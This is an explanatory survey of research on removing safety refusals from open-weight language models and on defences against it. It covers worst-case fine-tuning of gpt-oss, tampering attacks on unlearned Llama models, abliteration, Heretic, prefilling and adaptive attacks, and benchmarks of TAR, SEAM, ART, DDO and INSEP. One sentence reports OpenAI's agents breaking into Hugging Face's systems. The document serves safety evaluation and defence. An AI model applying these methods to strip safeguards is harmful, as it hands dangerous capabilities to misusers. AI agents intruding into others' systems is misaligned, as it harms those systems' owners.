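A developer that publishes a model's weights should expect other people to remove the model's refusals. The developer can privately remove them first and measure what the model does without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that these figures describe only the released version, while a determined attacker may use an altered one.

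### An attacker with a million dollars

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods.

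OpenAI's researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is trained to favor those that score well. They gave high scores to answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its abilities on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

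This test uses malicious fine-tuning rather than activation editing, but it covers much of the same danger and can also add abilities. A model that stays below a danger threshold after such fine-tuning would probably also stay below it after abliteration. But the test doesn't measure how many people could produce a model without refusals, which is possible with abliteration for a few dollars.

### What the model could do in biology

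Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could otherwise get, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology.

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to search the web while it worked on biology questions. They also trained it to find errors planted in laboratory protocols, because it trailed experts most at this in early experiments. They compared the trained model with a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI hosts o3 and had rated it below High. They also compared the trained model with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

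| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge: practical know-how that is hard to look up | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers about creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
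| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |

The Gryphon test is the clearest case of refusals hiding an ability. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. Even after fine-tuning, the model did worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit. On average, the model did about as well on them as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

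OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models without fine-tuning those models or giving them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was, and a fairer one would have strengthened the case for release.

OpenAI had also halved the amount of some biology data in the main training run, but this seems to have made little difference. The hosted model o4-mini, trained without that reduction, did about as well on the biology tests once the researchers had removed its refusals.

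### Hacking tests with no refusals to remove

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden string. They trained the model on 264 of them and tested it on others written for professionals. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

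The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals couldn't improve its results. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon. Like the smallest programming model that Carleo and colleagues edited, it failed because it lacked ability.

Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker looking for flaws in published code might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network probably could not.

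### The decision to release

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in cybersecurity or in biology and chemistry, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The company published the weights on 5 August 2025.

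OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the study may have underestimated what the model could do. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers didn't restore the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. But the study assumed an attacker with far more money and better methods than almost anyone who edits models at home.

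A more lasting weakness of comparing a new model with existing open ones is that it can miss small increases that add up. If each new model scores 2 points higher than the best one before it, no single release is a significant advance, but after ten releases the best score is 20 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

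### Open models released in 2026

The AI company Thinking Machines ran a similar test before releasing the weights of its model Inkling in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company tested Inkling internally, had four independent organizations test it, and fine-tuned it to bring out its worst-case capabilities. The company also considered whether Inkling could make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, for instance because customers can adapt it easily. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This assessment is broader than OpenAI's comparison with other open models, but its baseline also shifts as new open models are released.

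Government testers have been less thorough about removing refusals. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a test of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model that Abliteration.ai rents out. CAISI had downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so it could have edited the model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) names abliteration as a way to remove refusals and describes CAISI's results, which come from prompts alone, as a lower bound. But CAISI did not test a version with the built-in safeguards removed.

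How much this matters depends on the subject. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Editing the model would have changed little in those tasks. It might have changed more in biology, where GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions, though fewer than American models did. CAISI graded the biology answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so its report doesn't show how much an edited GLM-5.2 could help with a biological threat, which is what OpenAI had tried to find out about gpt-oss.

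CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), later jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but much worse than the leading American models, and its safeguards didn't block such work. AISI has argued that auditors need full access to open models, because they can't assess the risks of a modified model if they can only send prompts and read answers. Anthropic did edit GLM-5.3, but Z.ai had already released the weights and could no longer act on the result.

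### Whether attacks on internal states predict other attacks

Tampering with a model might also give warning of prompt attacks that nobody has tried yet. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B. Each had undergone unlearning, which here meant training intended to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. The researchers used eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions at different stages of each, and added one version that others had published.

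They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks, none of which was abliteration. Five used the prompt and six tampered with the model. Of the six, two disturbed its internal states, one deleted its least important weights, and three fine-tuned it, one of them on harmless text. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that some of the versions answered correctly. Guessing would give about 25%.

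| Version of Llama 3 8B | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The last version was the most resistant, but it could barely hold a conversation. In the other versions, prompts recovered little of what the training had suppressed, but tampering recovered most of it.

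Versions that recovered more knowledge when Che and colleagues disturbed their internal states also tended to recover more under prompt attacks, so attacks on internal states helped predict how prompt attacks would do. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text predicted this about as well. Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a cautious estimate of the worst a prompt could do. The better of two such attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions.

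AISI then supplied a prompt attack that it had kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 versions. The correlations were weaker with this attack, and the ones that held up were for deleting weights and harmless fine-tuning, not for attacks on internal states. The 65 versions are also weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be, because they all come from one model and most are stages of the same eight training runs.

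There is even less evidence about refusals. Che and colleagues also attacked nine versions of Llama 3 8B, one uncensored and the rest trained to refuse. Fine-tuning again did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on every version except the uncensored one. They found no clear correlation between tampering and those prompt attacks but did find one between tampering and a commercial multi-turn attack, though nine models are too few to settle the question.

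### Why failures found inside an open model count

Anyone who holds an open model's weights can change its internal states. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* mentions thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, which suggests that many people already do this. So if a tester changes an open model's internal states and it then gives dangerous help, a real attacker could get that help too. The assessment of the model should include that failure, even if no prompt would ever cause it.

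An attacker with access to a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the number of edited models shows that people will do it. Developers have not always tested for this. Che and colleagues note that Meta did not report any tampering attacks among the tests it ran before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3.

One objection to this argument is that the popularity of abliteration, a single simple edit, is not evidence that attackers would use every change an automated search can find. Such a search can alter a model far more than abliteration does, for instance by adjusting thousands of numbers separately for each request until the model produces a chosen answer.

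The correct answer can even come from the search rather than the model. If a tester looks for a change that makes the model choose C, the correct option in a biology question, the search may well succeed even if the model knows no biology. A search for a change that makes it choose B could have succeeded just as easily. This doesn't help an attacker who doesn't already know the answer. Che and colleagues therefore designed each attack to work on any question, not just one. If a single change raises the score on questions not used in the search, the model is probably drawing on knowledge it already had.

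The objection therefore limits which failures count, but it doesn't defeat the argument. A change that works on many requests and leaves the model competent resembles what people already do to open models. Such changes can also take little computation. In Che and colleagues' tests, an attack on internal states took 600 runs of the model and 600 of the backward calculations used in training. GCG, which searches for text to append to a request, took at least 5,120 runs and a few backward calculations.

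### Misuse and the model's own behaviour

If an edited model explains how to build a weapon, the knowledge is in the weights and a person can get it out. This doesn't show that the unedited model would volunteer the instructions, deceive its users or pursue a harmful aim on its own. Records of human misuse also provide little evidence of how the unedited model behaves.

An edit can also create the behaviour that a tester observes. A tester who had seen only one of Fafuła's edited copies might have thought the original model was just as optimistic about shares. Editing a model's internal states can suggest what to look for, but the tester still has to check for it in the unedited model. The argument for tampering tests is sound for misuse but does not extend to what a model does unprompted.

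### Hosted models

The argument also doesn't apply to hosted models, because outsiders can't set their internal states. For these models, the better reason to test by tampering is that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can do, as Che and colleagues found.

That estimate can be much too high. For the version of Llama 3 trained with representation rerouting, the best prompt attack raised the score by 2 points and the best tampering attack raised it by 40. A company that withheld a hosted model because of the 40-point increase would be reacting to an attack that its customers can't carry out. The increase would matter if someone stole the weights, and perhaps if the company sold fine-tuning. Otherwise, it is a reason to search harder for prompt attacks rather than a measure of the risk.

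### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Removing refusals only gives access to abilities a model already has, so it becomes riskier as open models become more capable. In August 2025, OpenAI could still point out that its fine-tuned model was weaker overall than o3, the hosted model it used for comparison. On an index of general capability that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, o3 scores 147.3 and gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8. By April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had reached 151.6. The margins of error overlap, and the index doesn't measure biology separately, but open models have probably passed o3.

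Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag is six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one.

The true lag may be longer. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimize more for public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

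In hacking, leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI did little to bring out the open models' full ability, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its simulated networks also had no defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October 2026. Anthropic's test on the Chrome browser, in which GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, would suggest a lag of about four months.

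These figures don't clearly show that open models are catching up, because the two estimates have moved in opposite directions. AISI's has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025, while Epoch's general estimate rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Even if the lag stays the same, the potential harm from open models grows because closed models keep improving. If a closed model reaches a dangerous level of ability and an open one follows six months later, the safeguards on the closed model give everyone else only six months to prepare. AISI cautions that open models may not keep pace with the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

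Biology may already be an example. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. CAISI puts GLM-5.2's general ability at about the level of GPT-5.2, a hosted OpenAI model from December 2025. This makes testing GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed more urgent than it was for gpt-oss, though it doesn't establish that GLM-5.2 meets OpenAI's definition of High.

The consequences are easier to measure in hacking. Epoch reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of one full attempt on its simulated network at about $85 for either Claude model and $46 for GLM-5.2.

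Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Hugging Face's experience doesn't refute this, since few hospitals have engineers who could set up an open model during an attack.

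## Three defences that try to keep refusal in place

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can also try to make its refusals harder to remove. Many safeguards of this kind are meant to resist fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two of them, TAR and SEAM, against attacks that involve no training. Before the attacks, the protected models complied with fewer than 10% of harmful requests in nearly every test. Afterwards, they complied with 16% to 96%.

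### Safeguards against fine-tuning

TAR (tampering attack resistance) trains a model against simulated attacks. In each round, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for several steps. It then measures how likely this copy still is to refuse rather than comply, and adjusts the original so that later copies will be more likely to refuse. Another part of the training keeps the model's ordinary answers, and its activations on ordinary text, close to what they were.

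SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. Fine-tuning repeatedly shifts the weights in whatever direction most quickly improves the model's answers to the training examples. SEAM trains the model so that the shift that improves harmful answers points away from the shift that improves ordinary ones. Fine-tuning the model on harmful examples should then make it worse at everything else.

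Neither method prepares a model for abliteration, which involves none of these training steps. Kuo and colleagues attribute this gap to the assumption that attackers must teach a model harmful behaviour. But fine-tuning often only removes the refusals, and making a model hard to teach doesn't stop attackers from using knowledge it already has.

The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model complied with harmful requests from three public test sets, before and after abliteration.

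| Test set | No added safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% to 85% | 2% to 73% | 5% to 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% to 97% | 0% to 96% | 4% to 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% to 97% | 1% to 93% | 29% to 33% |

The low end of the 16% to 96% range comes from smaller models. The paper's conclusion gives the top of the range as 97%, but only the model without an added safeguard reached that figure. The starting rates were under 10%, except for TAR on HarmBench.

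Kuo and colleagues also tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. On this model, prefilling alone raised the success rate by at most 9 points with either safeguard in place. Its effect was larger on some smaller models.

The success rates after abliteration overstate what an attacker could achieve with a published model file. A request counted as a success if any of up to 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful answer, but a published file contains only one version. With a single version chosen in advance, the success rate against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. Against TAR, it was 6%, 30% and 40% on the same test sets. Even by this stricter measure, SEAM gave little protection on BeaverTails and AdvBench.

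TAR did better, but its results are less certain. The paper reports an attack success rate on HarmBench of 33% in one table and 77% in another, for what it describes as the same attack. TAR also damaged the model, lowering its score on the MMLU exam questions from 68.0 to 47.4, while SEAM lowered it to 63.0. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore come from this loss of ability. Kuo and colleagues suggest another explanation, that TAR keeps harmful and harmless requests further apart in the model's activations, so the model can still distinguish them after the edit.

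### Training on edited copies

Kuo and colleagues responded with abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which simulates the edit during training much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. The training program estimates the refusal direction at each layer and tries removing it there. It then takes the edited copy most likely to give harmful answers, calculates which change to that copy's weights would make those answers less likely, and applies the change to the original model. It also trains the original to keep refusing harmful requests.

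The program measures how likely an answer is by its cross-entropy, which is the average, over the answer's tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token. If the edited copy gives every token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.69. If training lowers the probability to 0.1, the cross-entropy rises to 2.30. ART rewards the logarithm of the cross-entropy, so each further increase counts for less. This makes training less likely to keep lowering the probability at the expense of the model's other abilities.

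In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. It also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Adding ART to a model that already had SEAM lowered abliteration's success rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to one with TAR lowered that rate from 76% to 55%.

A further test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model compared abliteration with fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful.

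| Safeguard | Success rate after fine-tuning | Success rate after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART gave no protection against fine-tuning. SEAM gave almost none against abliteration and little even against fine-tuning, the attack it was designed for. Combining TAR with ART gave some protection against both attacks, but abliteration still succeeded on two thirds of the requests.

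These rates aren't comparable with those in the first table, because a different model judged the answers and the requests came from a separate part of BeaverTails. TAR's success rate after abliteration is 26% in the first table and 83% here, so the judge and requests may affect the rate as much as the choice of safeguard does.

Brugere and colleagues object that ART makes a model's resistance depend on the particular direction used in training. Their results on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model support this. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the model with ART scored 0.16 after ordinary abliteration but 0.60 after an edit by the automated tool Heretic.

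### Planting a decoy

ART is meant to keep refusal working after an attacker removes a direction. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, instead try to make the attacker remove the wrong direction. Their method, DDO, adds a signal to the model that differs between harmful and harmless requests but has little to do with refusing.

Neurons are small units within a layer that respond to a pattern in the activations and add something to the running sum. DDO first estimates the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, as an attacker would. It then picks a few neurons that normally contribute little and rewires them to respond when a request lies far along the refusal direction, and to add a large signal at right angles to that direction.

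In the toy example from the 2024 experiment, harmful requests average 6.4 along the refusal direction and harmless ones 1.4, a gap of 5. A decoy neuron's response grows roughly with the square of the request's position when that position is large and positive. If the response were exactly the square, the neuron would add about 41 for the typical harmful request and 2 for the typical harmless one. The gap along the decoy direction would then be about 39, nearly eight times the gap along the refusal direction.

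An attacker who takes the difference of means now gets an arrow that extends 5 units along the refusal direction and 39 along the decoy. The arrow's length is the square root of 5² + 39², or about 39.3, so its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only 5 ÷ 39.3, or about 0.13. Muhamed and colleagues prove more generally that the overlap between the estimated direction and refusal can't be larger than the length of the refusal part of the measured difference divided by the length of the whole difference.

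A large signal in an arbitrary direction can disturb the model or fail to mislead the estimate. When Muhamed and colleagues chose the decoy directions at random, abliteration still succeeded on 72.3% of requests. DDO instead adjusts the directions until the model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones as before, and changes as little as possible under a simulated edit. It also trains the model to refuse from the first word of its answer to a harmful request, because otherwise the model could learn to begin with "Sure" and then refuse mid-sentence. Abliteration succeeded on 41.8% of requests without this last goal and on 1.8% with all the goals.

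The next table compares DDO with defences that retrain the whole model, all on Llama 3 8B. ReFAT trains the model to refuse while the refusal direction is missing. Circuit breakers and RepBend change how the model represents harmful requests. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless but harmful-looking requests each model answered.

| Defence | Success of standard abliteration | Success of Heretic | Harmless requests answered |
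|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

Every defence in the table looks strong against the standard edit. ReFAT and latent adversarial training gave almost no protection against Heretic, although Heretic also works by removing directions. Latent adversarial training also made the model refuse most of the harmless requests. RepBend did best overall on this model, and DDO came close with much less computation.

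One run of DDO takes about two minutes on a single high-end graphics processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences. Finding good settings takes more runs. Muhamed and colleagues tried 30 settings for each of their main models, which would take about an hour. DDO kept the success rate of standard abliteration below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison and in seven further models.

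DDO has less effect on attacks that work through the prompt. It nearly eliminated successful attacks by GCG, which appends text to the prompt. But PAIR, which rewords requests, still succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 55.1% on the unprotected model.

### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan Chase try to reduce the difference that the attacker measures. Their defence, INSEP, trains the model until its activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference of means.

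To do this, INSEP needs a measure of how separate the two groups are. If *p* is a request's position along the difference of means, its separability measure is

*d* = (average *p* of harmful requests − average *p* of harmless requests)² ÷ (variance of *p* for harmful requests + variance of *p* for harmless requests)

The variance is the average squared distance from a group's mean, a measure of how spread out the group is. If the means are 6.4 and 1.4 and both variances are 1, *d* is 5² ÷ 2 = 12.5, and the groups hardly overlap. If the means are 3.0 and 2.5 and the variances are the same, *d* is 0.5² ÷ 2 = 0.125. The groups cover almost the same range, so you can tell little from a request's position about which group it belongs to.

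Because the score is divided by the variances, shrinking all the activations equally doesn't lower it. Halving every activation would reduce the gap from 5 to 2.5, but it would also reduce each variance from 1 to 0.25, so the score would still be 2.5² ÷ 0.5 = 12.5. To lower *d*, training has to reduce the gap between the means relative to the spread within the groups. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, training reduced the gap from 2.13 to 0.09 and raised the standard deviation within the groups from 0.39 to 1.33.

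Each round of training begins with 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The program selects the 64 of each kind that are easiest to separate and measures *d* for them at different layers. It then adjusts a small set of added weights to lower *d*, leaving the original weights unchanged. Using the easiest cases makes it less likely that an average will hide a group of clearly recognizable requests. The program also recomputes the difference of means every round, since an attacker would estimate it from the finished model.

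INSEP also trains the model to keep its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. Otherwise, the simplest way to make the groups overlap would be to make the model unable to recognize harmful requests, which would leave it no basis for refusing them. INSEP further trains the model to refuse even when its reply begins agreeably, which protects against prefilling.

The model can still refuse because harmful and harmless requests overlap along only one direction. Brugere and colleagues checked this in the small Llama model by comparing pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request lay further along the estimated refusal direction in 99.7% of pairs before training and in 48.8% after, which is about chance level. Along a different direction, the two kinds of request remained distinguishable in 99.9% of pairs.

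That other direction may not give the attacker a replacement, because a direction can distinguish harmful requests without controlling refusal. Removing it from the protected model gave a harm score of only 0.036, compared with 0.395 for the same edit on the unprotected one. Harmful and harmless requests already differed at the first layer of the original model, so the difference probably reflects what the requests are about rather than a decision to refuse. The two kinds of request can be far apart in one direction and overlap in another, so INSEP is compatible with the suggestion that TAR works by keeping them apart.

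### How a broken model can look safe

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences, using five attacks on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights: standard abliteration, Marshall and colleagues' affine version, an edit that removes several directions, and Heretic. The fifth is prefilling. The researchers trained each defence three times on each model because results can vary between runs.

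Such tests are usually scored by counting harmful answers, so a defence can score well by breaking the model. A model that produces gibberish, changes the subject or refuses everything gives no harmful help. When asked how to write a controversial blog headline, one model trained with ART replied that it wasn't sure what "controversial" meant. If the request had been dangerous, this kind of evasion would have counted as a success.

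Brugere and colleagues therefore multiply three numbers. The first is 1 minus the average harm score. The second is the lowest of three quality measures: the share of answers that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. The third is the share of its MMLU score that the model keeps, capped at 1. Using the lowest quality measure prevents a model from making up for irrelevant answers by writing coherently.

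AMRA, a defence that disguises the signals that carry refusal, had the lowest average harm of any defence on Qwen 2.5 7B, at 0.063. But only 52.7% of the protected model's answers addressed the question, and the model kept about 85% of its MMLU score. AMRA's combined score is therefore about 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.85 = 0.42, lower than the unprotected model's 0.47. INSEP had slightly higher average harm, 0.075, but its lowest quality measure was 0.936 and the model kept its full MMLU score, which gives a combined score of 0.925 × 0.936 × 1 = 0.87.

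| Defence | Average harm, Qwen 2.5 7B | Combined score, Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean score, all models | Mean score, strongest attack only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.075 | 0.864 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| ART | 0.351 | 0.607 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Booster | 0.382 | 0.551 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.355 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| None added | 0.504 | 0.471 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.517 | 0.459 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
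| AMRA | 0.063 | 0.416 | 0.378 | 0.326 |
| ReFAT | 0.696 | 0.291 | 0.391 | 0.230 |

Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning, and representation rerouting is another name for circuit breakers. AMRA's mean scores cover only seven models. The last column matters most for open weights, because an attacker can try every method and keep the best result. INSEP's mean score falls by only 7% when the strongest attack replaces the average, while latent adversarial training's falls by 58%.

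INSEP had the highest average score on all eight models. Its lowest was 0.629 on Mistral 7B, slightly ahead of ART's 0.614. On Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, it refused about 22% of harmless requests. On six of the eight models, some other defence reduced harm more than INSEP did, but each time by damaging the model. For example, latent adversarial training reduced harm to 0.003 on the smallest Llama model, which then refused about 87% of harmless requests.

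The comparison probably exaggerates INSEP's lead. INSEP's developers ran the benchmark, and they trained every rival with its published default settings rather than tuning it for each model. When they searched 100 settings for each of five defences on Qwen 2.5 7B, representation rerouting's score rose from 0.459 to 0.763 and ART's from 0.607 to 0.730. Tuning also raised INSEP's score, to 0.949, and INSEP with default settings still beat its tuned rivals. Each tuned result comes from a single training run.

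The results for ReFAT also vary widely between studies. Brugere and colleagues found it worse than no defence at all on Qwen 2.5 7B. Muhamed and colleagues tested a version for Llama 3 8B that others had already trained and published, and found that it reduced the success rate of standard abliteration to 4.4%. In their tests on other models, attack success against ReFAT ranged from 0% on Yi to 57.6% on Mistral. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on another.

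### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive evaluation assumes that the attacker knows which defence a model has and adjusts the attack to it. Testing a defence only against attacks that predate it can be misleading, because those attacks have not been adjusted to get around it. When a model's weights are open, an attacker can study the protected model for as long as they like.

Muhamed and colleagues ran this kind of evaluation on DDO and three trained defences, using Llama 3 8B. All four kept the attack success rate below 5% against standard abliteration. An adaptive attacker trying to defeat them raised it to 65% for DDO, 58% for RepBend, 60% for ReFAT and 75% for circuit breakers.

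The attack succeeded but left the attacker with a worse model. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the edited DDO model scored 5.82, compared with 7.89 for the original Llama model. The edited ReFAT model scored 4.01. A model that scores 5.82 still writes coherent answers, so the loss of quality reduces the danger but does not remove it.

DDO's 1.8% and 65% also come from different versions of the defence. The version in the adaptive test has several groups of decoys rather than one, which helps against edits that remove several directions. But a model can tolerate only a limited amount of added signal, so adding decoys makes each one weaker. If the defender divides a total strength of *B* evenly among *k* directions, each has a strength of *B* ÷ √*k*, so each of four decoys is half as strong as a single decoy would be. In one test, going from one group to four raised the success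 rate of a single-direction edit from 10% to 27%, but lowered that of a broader edit from 5% to 2%. A defender therefore has to guess which kind of edit an attacker will use.

Brugere and colleagues let their attacker estimate the refusal direction from the protected model itself and choose the most effective place to remove it. Most of these estimates used requests much like INSEP's training data, though INSEP also resisted the attack in a smaller test with unrelated requests. Under a more thorough version of the attack, the protected 1-billion-parameter Llama model's worst harm score rose to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the unprotected model. An extended version of INSEP reduced the protected model's score to 0.133.

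They did not test an attacker who optimizes a new direction for the protected model. They acknowledge this limitation and say that INSEP makes removal harder, not impossible. DDO faced a harder test, so INSEP's low harm scores and DDO's 65% don't show that INSEP is the stronger defence. Nobody has compared the two directly. DDO appeared in September 2026, after Brugere and colleagues had run their benchmark.

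Fine-tuning is a larger gap. Brugere and colleagues left it out of the main benchmark but tried a short fine-tuning attack on the small Llama model, which gave a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without any defence. None of the other defences helped much, and four of the seven did slightly worse than the unprotected model. Muhamed and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from the attacks that DDO is meant to resist. TAR had the opposite gap, and adding ART to it still left a success rate of 43% after fine-tuning.

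### Whether a higher cost is enough

The three defences can be useful without being perfect. Muhamed and colleagues argue that most people who remove refusals use simple public tools rather than fine-tuning, so a defence that defeats those tools would stop many of these people. The number of edited models grew after Heretic appeared, which supports this argument. Many of the producers who used Heretic had published only one model and might have given up if it had still refused. Across the eight models in the INSEP benchmark, INSEP reduced Heretic's average harm score from 0.820 to 0.081.

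One skilled person who gets past a defence can still supply the edited model to everyone else. A defence that stops nine out of ten people who try to edit a model might therefore reduce the number of edited versions by 90% without changing what the public can get. It would protect obscure models better, because fewer skilled people have a reason to edit them, and it might delay the first edited copy of a popular model. None of these studies measured such a delay.

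The defences also work only if the unprotected weights stay private. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that a hosting platform or distributor could apply DDO to a model before passing it on, because a run takes so little time. But their tests assume that the attacker has never had the original. If the developer has already published it, anyone who wants to remove the refusals can start from that version instead. DDO's speed would help more with new releases, including the fine-tuned models that companies and hobbyists publish, though protecting a fine-tuned model helps only if the model it was built from cannot do the same harm.

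## Two defences that assume refusal will be removed

ART, DDO and INSEP try to keep a model refusing, but attackers can still get past each of them, for instance by fine-tuning. A developer can instead assume that somebody will remove the refusals, and limit what the edited model can reveal. One way is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Another is to leave the knowledge in but train the model to give false answers once its refusals are gone.

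### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried the first approach on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers, from AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on the unfiltered text and the others on versions with the dangerous biology filtered out.

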